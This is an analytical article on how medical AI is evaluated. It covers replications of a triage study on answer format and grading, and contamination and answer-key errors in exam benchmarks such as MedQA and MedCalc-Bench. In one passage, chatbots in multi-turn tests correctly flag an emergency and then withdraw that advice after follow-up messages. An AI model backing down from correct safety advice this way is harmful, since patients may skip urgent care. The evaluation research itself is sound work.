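Fraile Navarro and colleagues at Macquarie University in Sydney posted the first version of their paper, a partial replication of the Mount Sinai study, in March 2026. Instead of the Mount Sinai vignettes, they used 17 scenarios that language models had written under a physician's direction, including a stroke, a tension headache and an asthma attack. Five models answered each scenario five times in each of two formats. In the constrained format, the models had to pick one letter under restrictions like Mount Sinai's. In the natural format, they replied to the same messages in their own words, and two automated graders converted the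 replies into triage levels. Accuracy was 63.6% in the constrained format and 70.1% in the natural format (p = 0.015).

The gap of 6.4 points (before rounding) overstates how much switching from Mount Sinai's prompt to ordinary conversation would raise scores, because the 63.6% is an average over two patient-style wordings, one of which left out measurements. When the team gave the models a structured message closer to Mount Sinai's and still required them to answer with a letter, the models scored 68.0%, only about two points below the natural condition.

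The team asked each model about a single asthma emergency 25 times in each format and counted how often the model recommended emergency care.

| Model | One letter | Free text | All of Mount Sinai's restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 12 of 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
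| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Three models went from 0–24% when they answered with a letter to 100% when they answered in free text, while the two Claude models' results did not change. This is strong evidence that the answer format can change what a model recommends, but it doesn't show how often that happens, because every reply concerns the same patient.

The result also changed with the wording. In a smaller test with five tries per wording, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care every time when the message was structured. It never did when the team reworded the message to sound more like a patient but kept the forced letter. With a shorter version that left out the measurements, all five models recommended emergency care in all five tries. GPT-5.2, which did so badly on this asthma case, correctly chose the emergency room for all 16 variants of Mount Sinai's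 symptom-only asthma case, with the original prompt and the forced letter.

The team also added Mount Sinai's other restrictions one at a time, using an asthma case and a ketoacidosis case. GPT-5.2 stayed at 5 correct answers out of 10 whether or not the prompt discouraged clarifying questions, and rose to 10 out of 10 when it could answer in free text. Permission to ask questions could hardly have helped, because nobody answered them in this test, so the unchanged score is weak evidence against OpenAI's emphasis on follow-up questions.

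### The original vignettes in four formats

By October 2026, Fraile Navarro and colleagues had added a second study, which used Mount Sinai's own 60 vignettes. They tested six models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 Instant, two Claude models and two Gemini models) in four formats. The first was the original prompt, and the second kept its wording but removed the instructions about how to answer. For the other two, the team rewrote each vignette as a message a patient might send, with the same facts, and asked for free text in one and a single letter in the other.

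| Message | Reply | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact original prompt | Letter, short explanation and confidence score | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, answer instructions deleted | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's voice | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten in a patient's voice | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

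This time free text did slightly worse than the exact prompt (p = 0.020). On the rewritten, patient-style messages, asking for a letter instead of prose raised accuracy by 5.7 points. Deleting the answer instructions from the original wording made almost no difference to overall accuracy (p = 0.81), so the small loss appeared only when the patient-style message and the free-text reply were combined. Most of the loss came from Claude Opus, GPT-5.3 Instant and Claude Sonnet, which scored 9.2, 7.5 and 3.8 points lower than with the exact prompt. The other three models stayed within a point.

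The p-values are probably too small because the team's tests treat different models' answers to the same vignette as separate evidence and don't account for each scenario appearing twice, with and without objective data. The team acknowledges this and plans an analysis that allows for it.

A more serious weakness is that the emergency column, like the original headline, rests on four vignettes about two patients. Breaking the column down by vignette shows where the formats differ.

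| Share scored as under-triage | Exact prompt | Instructions deleted | Patient's voice, free text | Patient's voice, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with laboratory results | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0% | 50% | 63% | 0% |
| Asthma, with objective data | 0% | 8% | 38% | 0% |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 67% | 83% | 100% | 83% |

When the ketoacidosis case included laboratory results, every model identified the condition in every format. The models usually missed the symptom-only asthma case, whatever the format. The two vignettes in the middle rows account for about three quarters of the rise from 17% to 50%, and the symptom-only asthma case accounts for the rest.

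A further experiment suggests that instructions can matter as much as the answer format. The team put a long instruction before the rewritten messages, telling the model to reason like an experienced triage clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon it needs attention. GPT-5.3 Instant then scored 90.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 66.7%. Each model answered each case only once, so small differences between models mean little. An early version of the software that read the answers also could not handle some models' text formatting and recorded false over-triage until the team corrected it.

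### How "be seen today" becomes a missed emergency

In the symptom-only ketoacidosis vignette, a 23-year-old man with type 1 diabetes has been very thirsty and urinating a lot. He feels slightly sick, but he isn't confused and can keep down small sips of water. The reference answer is D, go to the emergency room now. When the six models had to give a letter, they chose D in all 12 runs with the original prompt and in all 12 with the rewritten one.

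The models gave more detailed advice when they answered in free text. They told the man that his symptoms looked like ketoacidosis and that he should check his glucose and ketones immediately. They also told him to see a clinician that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't measure them.

The automated graders then had to assign that advice a letter on the triage scale. Their instructions were to score the main recommendation, which was "be seen today", and ignore the contingencies. The scale has no option between C (24–48 hours) and D (now), so the graders had to choose one of those. One grader gave C, which counted as under-triage, to nine of the 12 replies, and the other gave it to six.

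That label looks harsh given what the man would probably do next. The version of the vignette with laboratory results gives his glucose as 320 and his ketones as 2.8, both far above normal. One reply in the study set its threshold for emergency care at a glucose of 250. If he followed advice like that, he would go to the emergency department whether or not he had a meter. The plan is still riskier than D, because it depends on a sick person taking a measurement and acting on it, and he might stop reading at "today".

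In a keyword search of 720 free-text replies, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 60% made the advice to seek more urgent care depend on information the model didn't have, and 37% asked the patient a direct question. Of the 48 replies to the four emergency vignettes, 34 were conditional. These figures make OpenAI's account of its own re-run more believable, although they come from different models and the keyword search was rough.

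The symptom-only asthma case is harder to excuse. The models told the patient to be seen within hours, at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department, which the graders again scored as C. When the models had to pick a letter, they still mostly chose C. Here the disagreement is about whether the reference answer should be D. The physician who audited the Macquarie study did not think either asthma vignette needed a D. Medical Economics reported that Ramaswamy, the original study's lead author, told NBC News that "any doctor" would send the asthma patient to the emergency room. One dissenting physician is not enough to overturn a label that three others agreed on, but the correct answer is less settled here than it is for a stroke.

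### Why the result changed direction

Free-text answers improved results in the first Macquarie study and worsened them in the second. Fraile Navarro and colleagues offer three explanations. Some messages in the first study left out measurements, whereas the second kept every fact. The first study also removed several restrictions at once, so it could not show which one mattered. The researchers consider grading the most important explanation, because prose advice loses detail when a grader reduces it to one of four levels, while a letter answer doesn't have to be converted.

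Automated grading alone cannot explain the reversal, because automated graders also scored the free-text replies in the first study, where free text did better. Those replies would also have to have been easier to grade. They may have been, since advice to someone with meningitis leaves less room for conditional answers such as "today, unless".

The choice of cases looks more important. The first study's supplement includes a small test of the same five models on Mount Sinai's two symptom-only emergencies. With the exact prompt, two of the five models chose emergency care for the asthma patient and four did for the ketoacidosis patient. When the team removed the answer instructions but kept the patient's question, the graders agreed on emergency care for only one of ten asthma replies and three of ten ketoacidosis replies. So even in the first study, free text scored worse than the exact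 prompt on Mount Sinai's cases. Two vignettes are not much evidence, but the result is in the same direction as the larger test's.

To their credit, the authors weakened their claims substantially in response. The March title said that evaluation format, "not model capability, drives triage failure". The October title says that format, "not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure". They also withdrew the suggestion that natural conversation "rescues" triage. Kucharski cites an earlier version of the paper as making an argument similar to OpenAI's. Anyone who knows only that version will expect free text to improve the scores on Mount Sinai's vignettes, but it did not.

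### The right figure to compare with ChatGPT Health

With the exact prompt, the six models missed 16.7% of the emergencies, against 51.6% for ChatGPT Health, but the two figures cover different sets of prompts. Mount Sinai's 51.6% covers all 16 variants of each vignette, including those in which a relative plays down the symptoms. The Macquarie team used only the plainest variant. On that variant, ChatGPT Health missed 1 of 4 emergencies and the six models missed 8 of 48. The 95% interval for ChatGPT Health's rate runs from under 1% to 81%, which is too wide to show whether the six models are safer.

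The choice of variant can greatly change the result. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 all 16 variants of the two symptom-only emergencies. The model chose emergency care in 13 of 16 responses when the prompt had no remark from a relative, but in only 3 of 16 when it included one. Testing only the plainest variant would have missed this weakness.

The figure of one miss in four also makes ChatGPT Health look better than it usually does on these vignettes. It usually failed on the asthma vignettes, but it must have got at least one right to miss only one of the four plain prompts. The counts in the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* imply that, if one variant of each vignette were picked at random, it would miss at most one only about 17% of the time. The better estimate of its miss rate on these two patients is 51.6%,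 and 1 of 4 is the right figure only for comparison with the Macquarie results.

The Macquarie team also did not test ChatGPT Health itself. The team accessed the six models through programming interfaces, without the instructions and safety features that a company adds to a consumer product. None of the six was GPT-5 mini, the model named in Mount Sinai's study log.

### Changed advice or changed scoring

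The second study used the same patient messages for each format, but the models wrote a new reply each time, so the difference between 50.0% and 20.8% could come from a change in the advice, a change in how graders scored it, or both. A model that has to choose between C and D may become more cautious, and one that can write a paragraph may actually prefer a conditional plan. A cleaner test would be to ask the models for free text first and then for a letter in the same conversation, or to have graders score the existing replies on a scale that includes "today".

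The two graders disagreed on 11.5% of the free-text replies, which adds uncertainty to the results, and the disagreements were concentrated in cases that affect the under-triage rate. After the team deleted the answer instructions, one grader counted one of the six symptom-only ketoacidosis replies as emergency advice, while the other counted five. Across all four emergencies in that format, the under-triage rate was 46% according to one grader and 25% according to the other. The 35.4% in the table is the average of the two.

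A single physician, who is also one of the authors, checked the rewritten messages and audited the graders. The physician thought eight of the 60 rewrites no longer gave the same impression of urgency, and the team replaced eight rewrites as a result of the review. In the audit, the physician rated 20 of 23 sampled replies as safe. For each of 15 contested replies, the physician read the model's advice the same way as at least one grader, but disagreed with Mount Sinai's reference answer in more than half of them. This suggests that some of the models' apparent errors are disagreements between doctors. Because the team chose difficult cases for the sample, it doesn't mean that half of all the reference answers are doubtful.

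### What happens inside smaller models

Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for the point inside a model where the format takes effect. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, they ran the same 60 vignettes through three small models with public weights, which let researchers inspect the calculations behind an answer. The models were Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and the 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3.

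Whether free-text answers raised or lowered accuracy depended on the model. When messages were written in a patient's voice, switching from letter answers to free text raised the smaller Gemma's accuracy by 16.7 points and lowered the larger one's by 10.0. Qwen's fell by 6.7 points, which could be chance (p = 0.45). Switching to free text is therefore not a general correction for letter-based tests.

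The smaller Gemma often chose B, a doctor in the next few weeks, when the reference answer was C. When the researchers tried all 23 other orders of the four options, its accuracy rose from 55.0% to an average of 69.8%, close to its free-text score of 71.7%. Its choices usually followed the content of an option when the letter changed, so a preference for the letter B alone does not explain the errors. Something about the original layout, combined with the model's preferences among the options, accounted for most of the gap between its letter and free-text scores. A test that used only the original order would have made the model look much worse at medicine than it was.

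The researchers also trained simple classifiers to tell emergencies from other cases using the models' internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored between 0.95 and 1.00 in both formats while the model was processing the patient's description. Just before the model answered, they scored between 0.80 and 0.88 for the two Gemma models and about 0.5 for Qwen. Internal features linked to medical content had also become inactive by then. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues conclude that the format mainly affects how the model selects an answer, not how it processes the case.

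That interpretation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears from the numbers. These models process text from left to right, and the answer instructions came after the patient's description, so the internal activity during the description had to be the same in both formats. The signal of urgency also faded about as much before a free-text answer as before a letter, so the fading alone cannot explain why the two formats gave different answers. When the researchers altered features associated with the format, at most two of the 60 answers changed. The test with shuffled options is better evidence, because the researchers changed only the order of the options and the accuracy changed.

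Conditional answers did not explain the gap in these models. The graders jointly judged that the larger Gemma declined to commit to a single level in four cases, Qwen in two and the smaller Gemma in none. These counts measure something different from the 60% in the study of larger models, so the results don't necessarily conflict. An answer such as "Be seen today, and go to the emergency department if your ketones are high" commits to a level but is also conditional.

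### The same prompts on OpenEvidence

In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave all 960 Mount Sinai prompts to a different product, OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors that searches medical literature before it answers. It under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies, or about 8 of 64. All of these errors were in vignettes that gave only symptoms, where the rate was 25%. Adding objective data reduced the rate to zero. Relatives' remarks had no detectable effect.

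If requiring a letter answer were enough to produce a 52% miss rate, OpenEvidence should have had a similar rate. Its rate was lower, so the product or its underlying model must also make a difference. Jia and colleagues describe their result as a comparison with a historical figure, since they did not rerun ChatGPT Health alongside OpenEvidence.

"Errs on the safe side" fairly describes the emergency results, but the tool was not more accurate overall. It over-triaged 68.0% of the cases in which the patient could stay at home, slightly more than ChatGPT Health's 64.8%. Its accuracy on clear cases was 71.3%, but that excludes 31 responses in which it declined to choose a level. If those count as wrong, accuracy falls to about 67%, almost the same as ChatGPT Health's 66%. Whether they should is debatable, because all 31 came in response to symptom-only prompts about milder cases, and asking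 for more evidence may be the right response to some of them.

Mahmud Omar and Eyal Klang co-wrote both this paper and the Mount Sinai study, which probably made it easier to keep the materials identical. But the test is not an independent check on the vignettes or the reference answers, and like the original, it depends on two emergency patients.

### A psychiatric test where the format mattered little

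In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) wrote a separate set of 112 psychiatric vignettes with the help of language models. They gave 15 models each vignette as one long message containing all the relevant facts. The models recognised 94.4% of emergencies when they had to choose from four urgency levels and 96.2% when they could answer in a sentence. Overall accuracy rose from 53.2% to 58.9% with sentence answers, mostly because the models exaggerated the urgency of milder cases less often.

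The free-text prompt may explain why so little changed. It asked for a one-sentence recommendation that included the timing of any medical assessment. That left little room for a conditional plan and gave the grader something definite to score. In the Macquarie study, the patient only asked whether to be seen right away or wait. If this explanation is right, much of the apparent penalty for free-text answers comes from letting the model answer without giving a definite timing. We can't be sure, because the two studies differ in many other ways, including the illnesses and the amount of detail in the messages.

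This test used 28 emergency vignettes, compared with Mount Sinai's four. The models under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency responses (5.5%), with a 95% interval of 1.8–15.9% that allows for repeated use of related vignettes. This rate cannot be treated as a correction of the 52%, because psychiatric emergencies present different problems and Weilnhammer and colleagues tested underlying models instead of consumer products. They also did not test whether a model asks for missing facts, because their messages left nothing out. Some of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells a competing health assistant and paid for the clinicians' ratings.

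### Letting the patient answer

OpenAI's objection was about conversations, but none of these independent tests includes one. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call a multi-turn test the most important experiment missing from this literature, including their own work. Searches found no published multi-turn run of the Mount Sinai vignettes. OpenAI's re-run let the model ask questions, but the company has not shown whether anyone answered them.

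More turns might not improve the results. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes a test in which one language model plays the patient over several messages and another grades the conversation. Its developers applied it to health chatbots in South Africa, Kenya and India, using ChatGPT, Claude and a medical model called MedGemma. In some conversations, the chatbots correctly identified an emergency and then backed down. A test that stops after one message would have recorded those as successes. The cases differed from Mount Sinai's, and the developers say they fixed the problems before releasing or expanding the services, so this result does not show what ChatGPT Health would do. It does show that follow-up messages, besides adding missing information, can lead a chatbot to withdraw good advice.

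Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's answers in advance, which would avoid relying on a second model to play the patient. Mount Sinai's vignettes already contain many of these answers. A tester could start with the symptom-only ketoacidosis message, give the glucose and ketone readings from the fuller version if the chatbot asks for them, and score the advice at the end of the conversation. The asthma patient could supply a peak flow reading in the same way, but not a carbon dioxide level, which patients don't measure at home. This test would directly address OpenAI's objection, but estimating how often the chatbot misses an emergency would require many more cases than these two.

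## Medical exam scores: questions seen in training and wrong answer keys

Exam benchmarks have many more cases than the handful of invented patients behind the disputed triage figures. MedQA, the best-known one, has 1,273 test questions and a published answer key, so anyone can run it and get a fairly precise score. But that score can still be misleading if the model saw the questions during training or the key contains mistakes.

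### From revision websites to a measure of competence

Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) introduced MedQA in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* as a challenge for the question-answering software of the time. The English part has 12,723 questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), the exam for new doctors in the US. The team copied them from three revision websites, and they include mock questions as well as real ones, though people often talk about MedQA as if it were the exam itself. The team removed one wrong option at random from each question, leaving four, and set aside 1,273 questions for testing. The best program in 2020 got 36.7% of these right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

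By 2022 an OpenAI model had reached 60.2%, just above the 60% usually given as the human pass mark. GPT-4 scored 86.1% in 2023, close to the 87% given for human experts, and OpenAI's o1-preview later reached 96%. According to *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, such results spread partly because doctors and hospital managers already know what "passing USMLE" means. The scores can then easily lead to claims about clinical practice. For example, *Entity-centric evaluation of large language model responses for medical question-answering tasks* treats the passing scores of Google's Med-PaLM as a sign of its potential to help with diagnosis, although it also argues that accuracy alone is a poor measure.

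For a medical student, a pass is good evidence of competence because of everything that comes with it. The student has also spent years examining patients under supervision, and people who know the textbook tend to have picked up other skills on the way. There is no reason to expect the same package in a language model. This objection would apply even if the model had never seen a single question and the key were perfect. (What happens when members of the public use these models is a separate matter, which a randomised test has measured.)

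*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 models in September 2026 and found MedQA scores between 67.5% and 94.7%. The test included no models from Anthropic and only two small medical models from Google, so the best available model probably scores higher. Ten of the 14 beat GPT-4's 2023 result. The two leaders, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, each got about 1,205 questions right and the fourth-place model got about 1,196, a difference too small to show which model has more medical knowledge.

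### How a question gets into the training data

One MedQA question is about a 27-year-old man who has had pain when urinating for three days. He recently had unprotected sex on holiday. His urine contains white blood cells, but nothing grows when the laboratory cultures it. The answer is *Chlamydia trachomatis*, a sexually transmitted bacterium.

The question was already freely available online when Jin and colleagues copied it into their dataset, MedQA. They posted the dataset online and printed this question in their paper as an example. Others have since put MedQA on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. A developer who collects web pages for training can pick up any of these copies. The developer may search for known test questions and delete them, but a search for the exact wording won't find a student's paraphrase on a forum. During training, each copy makes the model slightly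 more likely to follow a description of this patient with the word "chlamydia".

Developers can also deliberately train on the 10,178 MedQA questions set aside for training. Jin and colleagues removed duplicates and then divided the questions at random, so a test question could still describe a patient very similar to one in a training question.

A model that sees an exam question in training can learn real medicine from it, as a student would. It might learn, for example, that white cells and a negative culture in a man with a new sexual partner suggest chlamydia. Contamination inflates the score only to the extent that the model has learned something that helps with this question but not with the next patient. That is hard to measure, so the objection is easy to raise but difficult to settle. OpenEvidence has raised it against a comparison with general chatbots.

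### Looking for contamination

The most direct way to check whether a model saw the test questions in training is to search its training data for them, for instance by looking for any run of 13 words that appears in both. But the companies behind the leading models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can rarely do this. The search also misses paraphrases and translations, and it can flag unrelated questions that share a stock phrase. For example, "Which of the following is the most likely cause of this patient's symptoms" is 13 words long and appears in many different questions.

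A second method needs only the model. The researcher shows it the beginning of a question and checks whether it continues with the original wording. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), Llama 3 reproduced a 30-token stretch for 3.1% of MedQA questions, while an older LLaMA model never did. One model with extra medical training reproduced the wording for 18.2% of questions when given a 50-token opening, and for up to 40% when given more of the question. Other models with similar training stayed between 3% and 5%, so the extra training does not always lead to this much memorisation.

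Newer models seem to recite very little text from test questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave 12 models the first half of 180 questions, 70 of them from MedQA. The models produced a nearly word-for-word second half in 10 of 2,160 attempts when the prompt named the dataset and in 4 of 2,160 when it didn't. This is good evidence against word-for-word memorisation, but weaker evidence that the models didn't see the questions in training, because a model may link a patient's symptoms to the right option without being able to recite the question's details. Developers may also train chatbots not to reproduce training text.

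The same study tried to catch this looser kind of memory by hiding the question and showing only the answer options. The best models wrote a question that matched the original about a quarter of the time. The abstract presents this under the heading of memorisation, but the supplement points the other way. Two runs of another model, Claude Opus 5.5, checked 120 of the matches and judged that 107 could have been worked out from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge. Neither run found a match that contained a distinctive detail of the original. Someone who sees chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis in a list can guess that the question might be about a man with urinary symptoms. (The prompt had asked for no invented patient details, so this check could have missed some real memories.)

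Nananukul and Kejriwal also found that models scored 7.4 percentage points higher on questions they could reconstruct, but some questions are easier both to answer and to reconstruct. When they compared models on the same question, those that could reconstruct it were not significantly more likely to answer it correctly (odds ratio 1.07, p = 0.43). The 25% figure is therefore poor evidence that the models had memorised a quarter of the questions.

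A third method compares questions from before and after a model's training cutoff, the date when its training data end. If the model does much worse on the new ones, contamination may have helped it with the old ones. MedBullets, a set of exam-style questions posted on social media since April 2022, once served this purpose. *Small Language Models Learn Enhanced Reasoning Skills from Medical Textbooks* (2024) describes the MedBullets questions as less likely to have been in the training data. All 14 models in the 2026 study scored lower on MedBullets than on MedQA, by 5.5 to 16.2 points. However, those models all came out in 2024 or later, so many of the MedBullets questions probably predate their training cutoffs. The questions are also aimed at later stages of the licensing exam, which could make them harder. Some may also be older than their posts, and one of the websites that supplied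 MedQA belongs to MedBullets.

National exams allow a cleaner comparison because they have known dates and similar difficulty each year. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested four models from 2025 on the 2019 and 2025 Japanese medical exams, 793 questions in all. GPT-5 scored 96.3%, or about 29 mistakes. If half of the questions came from each year and all 29 mistakes were in the 2025 exam, GPT-5 would still have scored about 93% on that exam. Seeing questions in training can explain at most a small part of such a score for any model whose training data ended before the 2025 exam.

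Researchers can also keep writing new questions. In November, *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) introduced MedEvalArena, a benchmark that can be regenerated whenever the old questions have leaked. Someone has to check the new answer key each time.

### Replacing the right answer with "none of the other answers"

Another approach is to change known questions and see whether scores drop. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of the questions. Six models, prompted to reason step by step, answered both versions of those 68.

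In the altered version of the chlamydia question, the options would be:

- A: None of the other answers
- B: Systemic lupus erythematosus
- C: *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*
- D: *Treponema pallidum*, the cause of syphilis

A doctor who thinks of chlamydia will notice that it is missing and choose A. A model that has only learned to connect this story with the word "chlamydia" has nothing to hold on to. It may pick tuberculosis, because white cells in the urine with a negative culture are a textbook clue for tuberculosis of the urinary tract. (This is an illustration, and the question may not have been among the 68.)

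All six models did worse on the altered questions.

| Model | Original, of 68 | Altered, of 68 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 (93%) | 57 (84%) | 6 |
| o3-mini | 65 (96%) | 54 (79%) | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, order uncertain | 60 (88%) | 42 (62%) | 18 |
| | 63 (93%) | 40 (59%) | 23 |
| | 58 (85%) | 33 (49%) | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 (81%) | 29 (43%) | 26 |

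The order of the three middle models is uncertain because the paper's text and table match the drops to the models differently. The published confidence intervals also seem to be based on 74 questions instead of 68, since their limits all convert to whole numbers of questions out of 74 and none does out of 68. For DeepSeek-R1, the interval runs from 2.70% to 18.92%, which is 2 to 14 questions out of 74. The intervals may come from an earlier version of the question set.

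These slips don't cast doubt on the direction of the result, since drops of 18 or more questions out of 68 are far too large to be chance. DeepSeek-R1's drop of six is less certain. The paper calls it statistically significant, but under an exact test it is significant only if no answer went from wrong to right. If seven answers went from right to wrong and one went the other way, the p-value would be 0.07.

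The paper's text also mistakenly describes the drops as the number of questions each model got wrong. Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* repeated the error, reporting that DeepSeek got six of the 68 questions wrong and Llama 26. According to the paper's own table, they got 11 and 39 wrong.

### Whether the altered questions are simply harder

A model that truly reasons would not necessarily score the same on both versions, although Bedi and colleagues argue that it should because the clinical reasoning stays the same. In the original question, the man's doctor only has to see that chlamydia fits better than the alternatives, while the altered one requires enough confidence to reject tuberculosis without a better option listed. The problem is greater when the question asks what to do next, because a second-best treatment may still be reasonable. This matters often, as 32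 of the 100 altered questions didn't pass the clinician's check. Because only one clinician checked them, a few of the remaining 68 could also have a defensible second answer.

Another, simpler reason may be that models give little weight to options that aren't real answers. When a Microsoft team replaced one wrong option with the word "Unknown" in a different test, scores rose by roughly 5 to 8 points, as if the models had one fewer option to choose from. A model that does this would do badly on Bedi and colleagues' questions even if it had the necessary medical knowledge and had never been trained on the originals.

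More reasoning doesn't clearly help either. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss at different levels of reasoning effort. Higher effort improved its results on all but two medical tests, one of which was a "none of the above" test. That result would be surprising if such tests mainly measured reasoning. But the two models that held up best in the 2025 experiment, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were the only reasoning models in it.

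Testing doctors on the same questions would help show how much of each model's drop came from the altered questions being harder. If doctors scored 85% on the 68 original questions and 70% on the altered ones, for example, added difficulty could explain DeepSeek-R1's drop of 9 percentage points but not all of Llama's drop of 38. Bedi and colleagues did not test doctors, so their results can't separate the effect of difficulty from other causes.

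Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, did include doctors, but used a different test. They wrote 100 new questions in which a familiar clue points to the wrong answer. In one, the patient takes blood thinners, which suggests a brain bleed, but has no brain. Five doctors averaged 66%, and the best of the models available in December 2024 scored 52%. The doctors did better, but the questions were written specifically to exploit the weaknesses of language models, and the doctors still got a third of them wrong. The study also had no ordinary version of each question for comparison, so it can't show how much harder "none of the other answers" makes a MedQA question.

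Bedi and colleagues' six models are now old, and neither of the two large 2026 studies repeated the substitution on MedQA. Warner and colleagues tested a milder change, shuffling the answer options. On Kim and colleagues' 100 questions, Grok 4's best and worst runs differed by 11 points when the order changed and by 2 when it stayed the same. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the difference was 5 points with shuffling and 2 or 3 without. The order of the options could still affect frontier models' scores, but the effect was small for two of the three.

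### Removing the picture or the options

*The Illusion of Readiness*, by Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), tested models on 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the accompanying medical image. GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the image and 37.7% without it, compared with 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the image because it usually refused to answer, which is arguably what a doctor would do.

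Something other than the image must have helped GPT-5. To find it, the team replaced wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. When all four wrong options were replaced, GPT-5's score without the image fell to 20.0%. GPT-5 may have seen the questions in training and recognised the original set of options. It may also have guessed the right answer more easily because question writers choose wrong answers that resemble it. Either would inflate a benchmark score, but this experiment can't distinguish between them because irrelevant options remove both kinds of clue.

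The evidence from shuffling the options is weaker. Without the picture, GPT-5 got 10 fewer of the 175 questions right after a shuffle, which Gu and colleagues take as a sign of shortcuts. With the picture, it got 8 more right, which they attribute mostly to chance or less interference from the wrong options. The two changes are so similar in size that they should be interpreted the same way.

In another test, the team replaced the picture in 40 questions with one that made a wrong option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. The authors acknowledge that the new pictures may have been harder to read. Like the experiment with "none of the other answers", this one has no doctors' scores on the changed questions for comparison.

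Newer models' scores drop most when the answer options are removed. Nananukul and Kejriwal asked 12 models 2,576 questions from MedQA and two other question sets, with and without the options. Without them, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost at least about 24 points. They conclude that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score reflects the ability to use the options rather than medical knowledge.

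Some of that drop is real, because recognising an answer is easier than producing one. But some of the questions make no sense without their options. One asks for "the true statement" about a baby tooth, and a model that can't see the four options could write a different true statement. Another MedQA question describes a man with signs of a motor neurone disease and asks what is "associated with the cause" of his symptoms. The answer key is a mutation in the SOD1 gene, so an answer about dying nerve cells fits the case but doesn't match the key.

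Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, decided whether each written answer matched the key. An expert, who was a vet, checked 50 of these decisions for the study and fully agreed with 49. That shows the grader could compare an answer with the key, but the check didn't measure how many of the answers marked wrong were medically acceptable. The 31-point drop therefore probably overestimates how much the models rely on the options. This study had no human comparison either.

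### Wrong answers in the key

Some of the questions that models get wrong have a wrong answer key. This has been known for MedQA since at least 2024, when Google asked US clinicians to recheck the test questions while developing a medical version of its Gemini model. The clinicians judged about 7% unsuitable for scoring because information was missing, the key was wrong or more than one answer was defensible.

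Several models now score more than 93%, so that figure is not an upper limit. Questions with missing information or two good answers can still have a usable key, so a model can get them right by luck or judgment. A model could also have learned the wrong keys from its training data. Checking how often a model's answers match wrong keys would test for this contamination, since a model with sound medical knowledge that hasn't been trained on those keys should rarely match them.

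Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for wrong answer keys among questions that models missed or disagreed on. None of the 12 models matched the key on 107 of the 3,076 questions in the study's four benchmarks, and on 94 of these at least eight models gave the same answer. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the 107, along with 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed and 60 that all 12 models had answered correctly. After a second review meant to defend the key, 65 of the 107 and 60 of the 445 still looked wrong, outdated or ambiguous, while none of the questions that all the models had answered correctly did. Removing the 125 suspect questions raised every model's score by two to three points and left the ranking almost unchanged.

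No clinician confirmed those judgments, and models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. The sample of 60 is also too small to rule out wrong keys in a few percent of the questions where every model's answer matched the key.

### The MedCalc-Bench audit

Label errors are a much bigger problem in MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether a model can calculate clinical scores from a patient's notes. One such score, HAS-BLED, estimates the risk of serious bleeding. The benchmark covers 55 calculations, with 10,053 training cases and 1,047 test cases. To save physicians' time, its developers had language models do much of the labelling. GPT-3.5 matched each set of notes to a suitable calculation, GPT-4 extracted the patient's values, and a script computed the answer. A model's answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the script's result.

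Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, checked the labels in three stages. First, Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed the label and working for every test case five times. It flagged 279 cases (26.6%) in at least four of the five reviews. A physician checked seven of the flagged cases and agreed with Gemini on all of them. Next, Gemini worked out the answers again without seeing the original ones. In 286 cases (27.3%), it either got an answer that differed from the original by more than 5% or found that the score could not be calculated.

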